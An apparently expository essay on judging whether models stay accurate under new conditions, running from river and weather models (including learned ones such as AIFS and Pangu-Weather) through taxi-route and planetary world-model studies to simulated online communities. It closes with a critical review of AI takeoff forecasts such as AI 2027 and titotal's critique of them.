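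More data don't always help, though. Beven reports that measurements from many places within a river basin have done disappointingly little to reduce equifinality. One reason is that conditions vary from place to place, so matching each measurement requires local settings, which give the model more freedom. Another is that a model's "soil moisture" may be an average over an area several metres across, while the instrument measures a handful of soil. The council that measured the valley's soil in one spot might therefore reject the right model.

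An experiment is often better than another measurement because the experimenter can choose conditions under which the rival mechanisms predict different results. The factory manager can reject the clock program after just one afternoon at a higher arrival rate. To test whether AI tools speed up research, someone could give them to some teams and withhold them from others. This would provide direct evidence about one link in the feedback loop, but not about the strength of the whole loop. Nobody could have run an experiment on the growth of the world's population. For targets like that, researchers have to rely mostly on evidence about parts and patterns, and more than one mechanism may still fit.

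### When the choice doesn't matter

If ten models fit the record and all forecast the same flow tomorrow, a forecaster can issue that forecast without knowing which model is right.

This is often correct, and Beven's account of rivers supports it. In many river basins, a burst of rain makes the stream rise and fall in much the same shape each time, and hydrologists can measure that shape fairly reliably even when they disagree about the processes that produce it. He writes that in such cases the ambiguity lies in the representations and not in the system. The foreman who uses the clock program to predict when the queue will be short is in the same position.

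The reply depends on the rival models agreeing over the forecast period, which the forecaster can check by running them all. How long they agree depends on the target. Steady growth and the doomsday equation gave similar populations for decades. In the AI example, suppose an observer measures A correctly after six months and forecasts from there with the well-fitting exponential, which grows by 20 per cent a month. If the accelerating curve is the true one, her forecast is 7 per cent too low for the next month, which may not matter to her, and 64 per cent too low for six months ahead.

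Agreement among the models a modeller has tried doesn't guarantee that other models would agree. Von Foerster and his colleagues would have found that hyperbolas with slightly different settings all predicted a doomsday. A model with a limit on growth would not have predicted one, but they would have had to think of including it.

Finally, the models' forecasts may all agree and still be wrong if conditions change. Beven points out that a forecast made with GLUE assumes that the models' errors will be similar to those in the test period. A forecaster on an ordinary river can usually rely on this from one day to the next, but not after the developers have paved the valley. Even tomorrow's forecast is then unreliable, because the runoff share in every model she kept was fitted to data from before the paving.

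## Whether accuracy survives new conditions and interventions

The river models forecast accurately until developers paved the valley. Studying machine-learned models can help researchers find out when accurate models fail like this, because machine-learned models forecast well although nobody wrote a mechanism into them. Retraining them on altered records can also reveal which past data their forecasts depended on.

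### How a learned weather model forecasts

A physics-based weather model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the usual method. Modellers feed the network the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment, compare its output with the real state 6 to 24 hours later, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. They do this over and over with about 40 years of data. In symbols, the network N learns to calculate

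x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

where x is the state of the atmosphere and Δt is the length of the step. To forecast ten days ahead, the modellers feed each output back in as the next input.

The network receives no equations, but physics still influences it through its training data. These data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by repeatedly correcting a physics-based model with observations. The data therefore largely obey physical laws.

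ECMWF now runs a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system, IFS. AIFS began producing single forecasts operationally in February 2025. In July, ECMWF (2025) added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show the range of weather to expect. Forecasters score an ensemble by taking the average distance between its forecasts and the outcome, then subtracting half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. Lower scores are better, and the subtraction keeps an ensemble from scoring worse merely for being uncertain.

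Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS beats IFS on most variables, with errors typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller several days ahead. That is a skill of 0.05 to 0.15 against one of the best physics-based models in the world, a far harder baseline than "tomorrow will be like today". Its better rainfall forecasts give between half a day and a day of extra warning. However, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the physics-based ensemble was still better at forecasting the wind speed that weather stations measure 10 metres above the ground.

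Tropical cyclones are a harder test because they are rare. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues ran three learned models on 178 cyclones and compared the results with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). They scored each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the storm's actual location.

| Season | Learned model | Storms it located better than the physics-based ensemble |
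|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% of 106 |
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% of 106 |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational version | 78% of 41 |
| 2025 | FGN | about 90% of 41 |

The storms and model versions differ between the two periods, so the table doesn't measure progress. In 2025, the learned models GenCast and FGN also underestimated the storms' strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference values.

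This weakness may come more from the training data than from the lack of equations, because cyclones are too weak in ERA5 itself. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a learned model that was also trained on a database of cyclones, and reports that it predicts intensity better than specialised physics-based models despite using far coarser input.

Good average results can hide failures in unusual cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned weather model, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Overall, it predicted their tracks better than physics-based models did, but it did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

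A learned model can also become less accurate when the weather is ordinary but its inputs change. AIFS starts each forecast from a description of the current atmosphere that IFS produces. When ECMWF tried starting the first AIFS ensemble from a new version of IFS, the forecasts got worse. So ECMWF trained a second version of the ensemble on data from the new IFS and introduced both in May 2026.

### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

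None of these scores shows whether a learned model has captured how the atmosphere works. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested this by giving Pangu-Weather atmospheres with added disturbances whose effects meteorologists already knew. They began with the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. At every step they subtracted the change the network would have made to this average, so that the atmosphere changed only in response to the disturbance they added.

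In all four experiments, the effects of a local disturbance spread outward at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it. When they steadily warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day, waves travelled from there into the middle latitudes, much as theory predicts. A disturbance over the western North Pacific grew into storms with realistic fronts.

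In another experiment, they created an area of low pressure several kilometres up, with no wind around it. Air should start to flow into the low, but the earth's rotation should turn it until it circles the low. In Pangu-Weather, the air was flowing inwards at about 5 metres a second after one hour. By three hours it had reached about 10 metres a second and begun to turn, and after six hours it was flowing almost entirely around the low.

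The last experiment placed weak areas of low pressure in the Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below their surroundings failed to develop, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes and followed the usual track to the north-west. (Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.) One storm would have grown rapidly, but it decayed when all the water vapour was removed from the air.

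These results are evidence against the idea that Pangu-Weather merely replays old weather maps. But Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively, judged most of the results by their general pattern, and did not run a physics-based model for comparison. The network could also pass some of the tests without the right mechanism. Real hurricanes draw their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Pangu-Weather does not explicitly calculate that heat, and Hakim and Masanam note that it has learned an association between moisture and storm growth. Such an association, learned from past storms, would be enough to make a dry storm decay.

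### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

A disturbance that looks unfamiliar may still resemble something in 40 years of global weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled the network's training data. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, an earlier relative of FourCastNet 3, from scratch, five on each of five datasets. They tested the copies on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, which they defined as storms with a central pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5.

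| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no storms of Category 3 to 5 | About as good |
| All data with storms of roughly Category 3 to 5, also a quarter | Pressure hardly fell below 980 hPa |
| Only the data with such storms in one ocean basin | Many storms in that basin fell well below 970 hPa, but with larger errors |

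The copies trained without strong cyclones failed badly on Hurricane Lee in 2023. Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day, but every forecast from those copies had the storm weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

Yet those copies forecast the world's weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones as well as the others did. Strong cyclones are so rare that failing on all of them barely changes a global average. A modeller who held out a random sample of days and looked at the average error would have missed this failure. To find it, she would have to hold out a whole class of events.

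The last row of the table is more encouraging, because a copy trained without strong Atlantic cyclones could learn about them from the Pacific. The training data also contained deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in mechanism, as those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a later study by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), applies the same distinction to a real event. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the area around Dubai in 12 hours, but the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the timing correctly but forecast less than 33 mm. Many storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more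 to other parts of the northern hemisphere, and the evidence suggests that the successful models had learned from those. Sun and colleagues found no sign that these models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. They did not repeat the full experiment of retraining the models without the similar storms, because it would have cost too much.

A physics-based model doesn't depend on past examples in this way. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm well, and Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that such models still do better than learned ones on record-breaking extremes.

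The cyclone experiment also complicates the case for requiring the right mechanism. In a real cyclone, the wind circling the centre is in balance with the pressure pulling air inwards. Sun and colleagues found that none of the copies of the network they checked reproduced this balance within about 200 km of the centre, including those that had seen every storm and forecast the strongest ones fairly well. Whether the network had seen similar storms distinguished the good forecasts from the bad ones.

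### Small errors that don't grow

Another test concerns the form of chaos that meteorologists call the butterfly effect. A tiny error in the description of today's weather eventually ruins the forecast. The error grows fastest while it is small, because it starts in small, quick movements of the air and spreads to larger ones. Making an already tiny error smaller therefore extends the forecast very little, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

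Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks this effect. Its errors grow, but very small ones grow no faster than larger ones. If errors of every size doubled every two days, cutting the initial error to a thousandth would delay the forecast's failure by about 20 days, and cutting it by the same factor again would add another 20. In the real atmosphere, almost all of that gain would disappear, because the smaller errors would grow faster and catch up with the larger ones within a day or two.

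Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this fault helps the forecasts. The training data leave out the smallest and quickest movements, so the network learns their average effect on larger weather systems without acquiring the errors that they spread. Pangu-Weather offers a way to test this, because it consists of four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network alone, the one-hour version came closest to the butterfly effect. But its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. (They counted a forecast as useful while the correlation between its departures from normal weather and the real ones was above 0.6.)

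The difference in step counts weakens this comparison. A nine-day forecast takes 9 steps with the 24-hour network and 216 with the one-hour network, so some of the loss may come from errors that accumulate at each step. The one-hour network also produced too much small-scale variation, which suggests that not all of its error growth was realistic.

Better evidence comes from a much simpler artificial system, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where the researchers could supply everything that was missing. Networks trained only on coarse data for the slow variables forecast them well but did not show the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

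They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, so a physics-based calculation run in reverse quickly becomes unstable. The networks reconstructed the weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A model that behaved like the real atmosphere should not have been able to do this.

This is a clearer case than Arakawa's of a model that forecasts better by misrepresenting its target. Misrepresentation doesn't always help, though. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), adding physical constraints to AIFS substantially improved its rainfall forecasts. Misrepresentation also matters for some purposes. Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network forecasts much better than Arakawa's model ever did, but it would be a much worse guide to how far ahead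 anyone could forecast the weather.

### Orbits and street maps

The atmosphere is too complicated for anyone to write down everything a perfect model of it would contain. Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied systems for which this is possible. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without giving them a map. The networks learned to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far, and almost every turn they predicted was legal.

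The researchers then tested whether the predictions were consistent with any single map. Two routes that end at the same junction must allow the same turns afterwards, but a network trained on the shortest routes treated such pairs alike only about one time in ten. When two routes end at different junctions, some series of turns must be possible after one but not the other, and the network missed most of these differences. The map that the researchers drew from the network's directions contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others.

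Replacing about 1 per cent of the taxi network's turns with other legal turns cut its success rate from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds. A network trained on random journeys coped far better with these forced detours, presumably because it had seen what happens after all sorts of odd turns. It also scored much higher on the tests of consistency. This suggests that the tests are relevant even to a passenger who only cares about arriving, though they may be too strict, since a network might fail them by giving a small probability to a turn it would never choose.

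A more common way to look for a map inside a network is to train a small second program, called a probe, to read the current location from the network's internal activity. This worked about nine times in ten for the network with the incoherent map. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that such a result proves little, because a probe can show that information is present in a system but not how the system uses it.

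In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and a slightly different group turned to planets. They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravity makes such predictions possible from a simple rule, that the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers gave it some further training on a small number of known forces and asked it to predict others. The idea is that a learner with few examples has to fall back on what it already assumes. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best described the predicted forces. It returned complicated nonsense, and a different formula for each sample of solar systems.

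This test is open to more serious objections. A network doesn't need forces to predict a planet's next position, because it can extend the curve the planet has followed so far. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The further training could also have failed to bring out something the network had learned, so the result shows only that it did not readily use a force law.

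The result may also depend on how the network was built. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that similar networks fitted ellipses when given a long history of a planet's positions, but developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces when given only the most recent ones. If so, the failure comes from a particular way of training rather than from learned models in general.

A model that only extends the planets' past elliptical orbits can predict where Mars will be next year, but it can't predict the effects of an intervention. If half of the sun's mass vanished, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving at exactly escape speed and would never return. The model would still predict a circular orbit.

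### What success under many conditions implies

So far the models that forecast well in one set of conditions have often failed in others. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, proves a result about systems that keep performing well when conditions change. The result applies to agents, meaning any systems that make decisions. An agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best possible decision-maker. If its regret stays low across a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, its decisions are enough to work out an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. The lower the regret, the more accurate the causal model.

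Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a storm and wins one point for each correct bet. Researchers want to know the chance, p, that low air pressure causes a storm, but they can learn it only from the agent's bets. They tell the agent that with probability q they will force the pressure down, and that otherwise they will prevent any storm. The chance of a storm is then qp, so the agent does best by betting on a storm whenever qp is above 0.5. If the researchers raise q gradually and a perfect agent switches to betting on a storm when q reaches 0.625, then p must be 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 0.8.

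A good but imperfect agent might switch slightly too early or too late. If it never loses more than 0.05 points on average, the researchers can conclude only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. They can also force the needle down without changing the pressure. A low-regret agent won't treat this as a reason to expect a storm, so the researchers can infer from its bets that the needle has no effect on storms.

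The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the other things that its success depends on. This is true of a bet on the weather but not of a central bank's choice of interest rate.
- No single decision is best under all conditions. Otherwise the agent could succeed by always doing the same thing.
- The agent knows what has changed before it decides.
- The changes are varied enough to alter each relevant cause separately, and to combine such changes with different probabilities.

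There are also rare, finely balanced cases in which the result fails.

Success under one set of conditions is almost no evidence that a simulation will stay accurate under new conditions or interventions. As long as nobody touches the barometer, an agent that relies on the needle and one that relies on the air pressure make the same bets and have the same regret, so an observer couldn't tell from their records which of them understood storms. A weather model that has forecast thousands of ordinary days is in much the same position, because those days cover only a narrow range of conditions.

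The theorem also shows that the causal information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. This is a weaker claim about structure than its title suggests, because the agent need not store the information as a separate model or work as the target does. The factory manager's list of arrival rates and longest queues would contain all of this information if it covered every possible change, though nobody could compile such a list.

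### Matching outcomes with and without an intervention

If the goal is to get the responses right, perhaps evaluators should test them directly and ignore the mechanism. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes roughly this for simulated online communities whose members are language models, which would be used to test policies before a real platform adopts them. Under the paper's criterion, a simulator is adequate if an outcome is about as common in the simulation as in reality, both with and without the intervention.

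Their example is a program that replies to the first rude message in a discussion and tries to calm things down. Suppose researchers simulate 1,000 discussions without the program and the same 1,000 with it. Without it, 300 turn into severe harassment, and with it only 80 do. If the program never makes a discussion worse, it prevented severe harassment in 220 of the 300, or 73 per cent. Of the 920 discussions that stayed civil with the program, the same 220, or 24 per cent, would have turned into severe harassment without it. A moderator would use the 73 per cent to judge whether the lack of a reply caused a particular fight, while a designer would use the 24 per cent to judge how much of the site's civility is due to the program.

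These percentages describe the simulation, and the researchers would need a real trial to see whether they apply to the platform. Suppose a trial finds that 300 of every 1,000 discussions turn to harassment without the program, as in the simulation, but 200 do with it. The program would then prevent 100 cases, not the 220 that the simulator predicted. The simulator would fail the standard that Goyal and colleagues propose because it predicted more than twice the real benefit, even though it reproduced the platform's past record perfectly.

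A simulator could pass this test and still misrepresent the program's effect on individual discussions. The simulated program might calm 250 discussions and inflame 30 that would otherwise have been civil, harming the people in those 30 while reducing the total number of uncivil discussions from 300 to 80. A second simulator could produce the same totals with the program calming 220 discussions and inflaming none. Goyal and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend looking at how the effect varies between discussions. Researchers can do this easily in a simulation by running the same discussion with and without the program. On a real platform each discussion happens only once, so they can check the variation only between groups, such as new and experienced users.

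This test is still much better than asking whether the simulated messages are believable, and it measures accuracy under intervention much more directly than a forecasting record does. It also partly answers the Lucas critique, because a simulator that ignored how people adapt to a policy would get the second rate wrong once they had adapted.

### Interventions nobody has tried

A platform with reliable results from a real trial of the program doesn't need a simulator to predict what the program does. The simulator is valuable for policies that nobody has tried, but those have no real rates to compare with its predictions. The test therefore makes structural validity unnecessary only where the simulation is least needed. For untried policies, evaluators must decide whether the simulator's accuracy on past interventions is a reason to expect accuracy on a new one.

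A modeller with results from ten real interventions can gather evidence about whether a simulator's accuracy extends to new ones by calibrating it on six and checking whether it predicts the other four. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a simulator would be useful even if it only ranked interventions correctly by the size of their effects. The cyclone experiment shows that it matters which cases the modeller holds out. If all ten interventions are kinds of automatic reply, a random four will resemble the other six, and the simulator could pass without being any use for predicting the effects of a ban. Calibrating on replies and testing on bans would be more informative.

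Evidence about the mechanism helps too, especially evidence that the model hasn't left out something important. Méloux and colleagues compared more than 30 ways of scoring an explanation on ten simulated systems whose correct explanations were known. They also made faulty versions to see which scores would detect the faults. Scores based on matching the systems' output did not detect them reliably. Only scores based on interventions did, and only when the researchers also intervened on the parts that an explanation had left out, to check that these made no difference. The school simulation, which left out the pupils, would have failed such a check.

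The best of their scores could give a stable answer after as few as 30 interventions. But they had complete control over artificial systems, and nobody can intervene on 30 randomly chosen features of a society.

Evaluators therefore need to know more about the mechanism the further a new intervention departs from those already tested. Suppose the simulator's forecast matched the results of a real trial of the calming program, and the platform now wants the program to reply a minute sooner. This change works in much the same way as the one already tested, so the match is good evidence that the simulator can forecast its effects. If the platform wants to ban anonymous accounts instead, some users may leave and others may join. A simulator that keeps the same users in every run cannot represent those changes, however closely it matched the earlier trial.

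## Testing models of AI takeoff

Models of AI takeoff predict how fast AI capability will grow once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. This hasn't happened yet, so the models can't be checked against past cases the way a simulated online community can be checked against past trials. Takeoff modelers can still compare their forecasts with progress so far and look for evidence about each link in the feedback loop that is supposed to drive the takeoff.

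### The feedback loop that the models share

Many takeoff models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

When the model is applied to AI, A is software efficiency, meaning how little computing power the software needs to reach a given result. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β is positive because ideas get harder to find, so if L stays fixed, the growth rate of A falls as A rises.

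Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI can reverse this. Suppose AI does the research. As A rises, each copy of the AI needs less computing power, so a fixed stock of computers can run more copies. Labour is then L = KA, where K is the amount of computing power, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δK^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation for accelerating growth from the doomsday example, with ε equal to λ − β. Suppose β is 0.5. Each time A doubles, ideas become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. The doubled workforce raises it by 52 per cent if λ is 0.6, but only 32 per cent if λ is 0.4. Overall, the growth rate rises by 7 per cent in the first case and falls by 7 per cent in the second, so a modest change in λ determines whether the model produces a takeoff or a slowdown.

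Ord warns that some of the most dramatic results come from the form of the equation. When the rate of progress is a power of A, any growth that is faster than exponential becomes infinite at a fixed date. If the rate is A log A instead, growth is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. He also points out that building and testing each new system takes time. If it takes at least ten days, there can be no more than 36 generations in a year, so capability might rise enormously in that year but could not become infinite.

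### The main models

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, was an early attempt to simulate the whole takeoff process. The user estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do all human cognitive work, and how much less it would take to train one that could do a fifth of that work. In the model, as AI takes over tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips as well as the rest of the economy.

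In GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025, more of the feedback runs through investment. Automation raises economic output, which pays for more chips and research, and these lead to further automation.

The best-known takeoff forecast is AI 2027, a month-by-month story that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. In the story, AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes far better than people at every cognitive task about a year later. The group also published a timelines model to explain why it found those dates plausible. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes two versions of this model. The simpler version uses data on AI time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long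 they would take a skilled person. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the level they thought a "superhuman coder" would need. The more complex version started from the date when AI would match the best people on a set of research engineering tasks, then added guesses about how much longer AI would take to handle real work.

In December 2025 the group replaced this with the AI Futures Model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, described the change in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The new model relates the time horizon to "effective compute" (the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software) rather than to calendar time. Companies can't keep increasing their spending and hiring at recent rates for long, so extrapolating the trend over calendar time would be misleading.

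In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power, but they don't forecast when this would happen.

| Model | Main inputs | Where the feedback acts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Computation needed to automate cognitive work; growth in spending | Software, chips and the economy | Years between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all |
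| GATE | Investment; computation needed to automate tasks | Mainly investment | Paths of automation, investment and economic growth |
| AI 2027 timelines model | Trend in time horizons; horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Speed of software research | Date of the first superhuman coder |
| AI Futures Model | Time horizon as a function of effective compute | Coding, then AI research as a whole | Dates of automated coding and later milestones |
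| Cunningham and colleagues | Strength of each link in the loop | Software efficiency | Whether progress would keep accelerating |

### How AI 2027 did in its first year

AI 2027 made numerical predictions for 2025, which its own forecasters later compared with what happened. They expressed real progress as a share of the predicted pace. For example, if a test score was predicted to rise by 20 points in a year and rose by 13, progress was 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The overall figure for 2025 was also roughly 65 per cent. A later estimate put it nearer 75 per cent, and an update in August 2026 gave 70 to 90 per cent.

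This is a respectable record for a story that critics called science fiction, but the grade is less reliable than it looks. It averages test scores, company revenues and other unlike things, so it depends on how much weight each one gets, and the people who chose the weights were grading their own work. The grade also doesn't measure forecasting skill, because it doesn't compare the story with a baseline such as a steady continuation of METR's trend.

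Even a perfect grade would have provided little evidence about the feedback loop. In the timelines model's central setting, AI sped up software research by about 10 per cent in early 2025. The model treated software and computing power as equal halves of progress and assumed AI sped up only the software half, so the feedback made total progress about 5 per cent faster. If the forecasters had removed the feedback loop, they would have made almost the same predictions for 2025 and received almost the same grade.

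The grade says almost as little about the shape of the trend. The forecasters started from a time horizon that doubled every 4.5 months, and were split on whether it would keep doubling at that rate or whether each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. After one year, the accelerating version gives a horizon only about 21 per cent longer than the steady one, and METR's measurements of individual AI systems are not nearly that precise. After three years, it gives a horizon about 155 times as long. (Even the ideal observer whom Li and colleagues imagined had to wait a long time to tell two such curves apart.)

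The feedback should be easier to see by now, since in the story AI is speeding up software progress by 1.5 times in early 2026. But higher spending and more staff also affect the overall trend, so their effects have to be separated from the feedback. The main measure is also reaching its limit, as METR says that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of work, and Lifland thought ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, those horizons are about four and ten doublings above 16 hours. The real gaps are larger, because the forecasters set those levels for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, whereas METR's usual measure is 50 per cent.

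The grade is some evidence about takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that he expects the time until coding is automated and the speed of progress afterwards to be closely related, since both depend on how much capability each extra unit of research and computing power adds. If so, slow progress in 2025 is a reason to expect a slower takeoff, though not necessarily one slower in the same proportion. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, automated coding would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. The story's one-year interval between automated coding and superintelligence depends on the strength of the feedback, which the grading didn't measure.

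### titotal's critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines model, mostly about its accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite at that point.

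The table shows how long the curve takes to reach each forecaster's requirement for a superhuman coder, starting from the 15-minute horizon the model used. It leaves out the feedback from AI research, which would shorten all four times.

| Horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

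With the accelerating curve, neither the requirement nor the starting point makes much difference. If AI in 2025 could handle only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, the curve would still reach ten years of work in 45 months, eight months later than if it started at 15 minutes. The forecasters also fixed the 10 per cent in the original model, although they let most of the other numbers vary from run to run.

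The curve becomes steep within the years that the model was supposed to forecast, and the forecasters gave little evidence that it would. This is a more serious problem than the curve going to infinity. The forecasters stopped using the curve once AI reached the required level, and Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes the infinite part will happen.

titotal also ran the model backwards. Its equation for the feedback implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up software research by only 3 to 30 per cent. With the feedback included, the central version of the accelerating curve did not match METR's data for past systems. Even the version that the forecasters called exponential was accelerating, because they had applied the feedback to that one too.

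Other problems were failures of verification, because the program did not do what its description suggested. The forecasters described fitting an S-shaped curve to AI scores on the research engineering tasks to find out when AI would match the best people, but the code never used that curve. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand, and one forecaster's most likely date fell outside the range the curve had given. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the description did list the dates. A graph that the group had shared widely as an illustration of the forecast also did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, while the code used 10 per cent.

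The most general criticism was that other curves fit the past equally well. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. By adding plausible reasons to ignore some of the data, titotal produced six stories in which superhuman coders arrived within a year, in ten years, at various dates in between, or never. This is another example of equifinality, made worse by the scarcity of data.

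### What the forecasters conceded

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the program had a bug in its feedback calculation, that their graph was unrepresentative and that their case for the accelerating curve was underdeveloped. They also dropped one of their arguments for the curve, that companies had been releasing new systems sooner after training them. As titotal had pointed out, a shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster than it was.

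Fixing the bug made the central forecast about nine months later. According to AI Futures Project, all the corrections prompted by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson, plus a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's central date in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

The group replied that revisions of this size are normal in a young field. It gave Davidson's model as an example, saying that correcting some of the model's key numbers would move its central date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. The example shows that the AI 2027 group was not unusually careless, and that mistakes in these models don't always make takeoff look earlier. But if correcting a few inputs can move a forecast by ten years, users should allow for errors of that size in models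 that nobody has examined so closely.

Fixing the bug also made the model agree much better with the forecasters' estimates of how much AI had sped up research in the past. The accelerating curve also fit METR's past data better, while the steady curve fit it worse. The group said it had been lucky, because nobody had checked the model against the past before publishing it. The corrected accelerating curve therefore has some replicative validity that the forecasters did not tune it to have, though titotal's rival curves show that matching that data proves little.

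The forecasters moved further away from titotal on the main point, the accelerating curve. They originally gave it a probability of 45 per cent. In the AI Futures Model, Lifland gives about 90 per cent to some form of acceleration, with a wide range of possible strengths. His main argument is that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length, so its time horizon will be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, whereas someone who can do a 100-year task has already learned nearly everything needed for a 500-year one.

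If AI does surpass people at everything, the first argument shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but not when. The time horizon could keep doubling steadily until 2035 and only then accelerate. Lifland largely accepts this. He told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree wildly about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. He set the shape mainly by judging how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast, and he gave a little weight to past data.

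His explanation makes a prediction that researchers can test separately. AI systems currently succeed less often as tasks get longer. If they are catching up with people in the skills that long tasks require, such as noticing mistakes and changing plans, that decline should become more gradual over time. Lifland said in the interview that this does not seem to be happening yet. This is weak evidence, since he expects the change eventually and gave no date for it, but it is more directly relevant to his mechanism than another point on the trend line would be.

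### Whether the feedback is strong enough

A more direct approach is to measure the feedback. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues try to calibrate, the loop has three links, and progress keeps accelerating by itself if their strengths multiply to more than 1:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth in software efficiency divided by the growth in research effort that produced it. This ratio accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. From past systems, they estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which in their units is a strength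 of 6.5.
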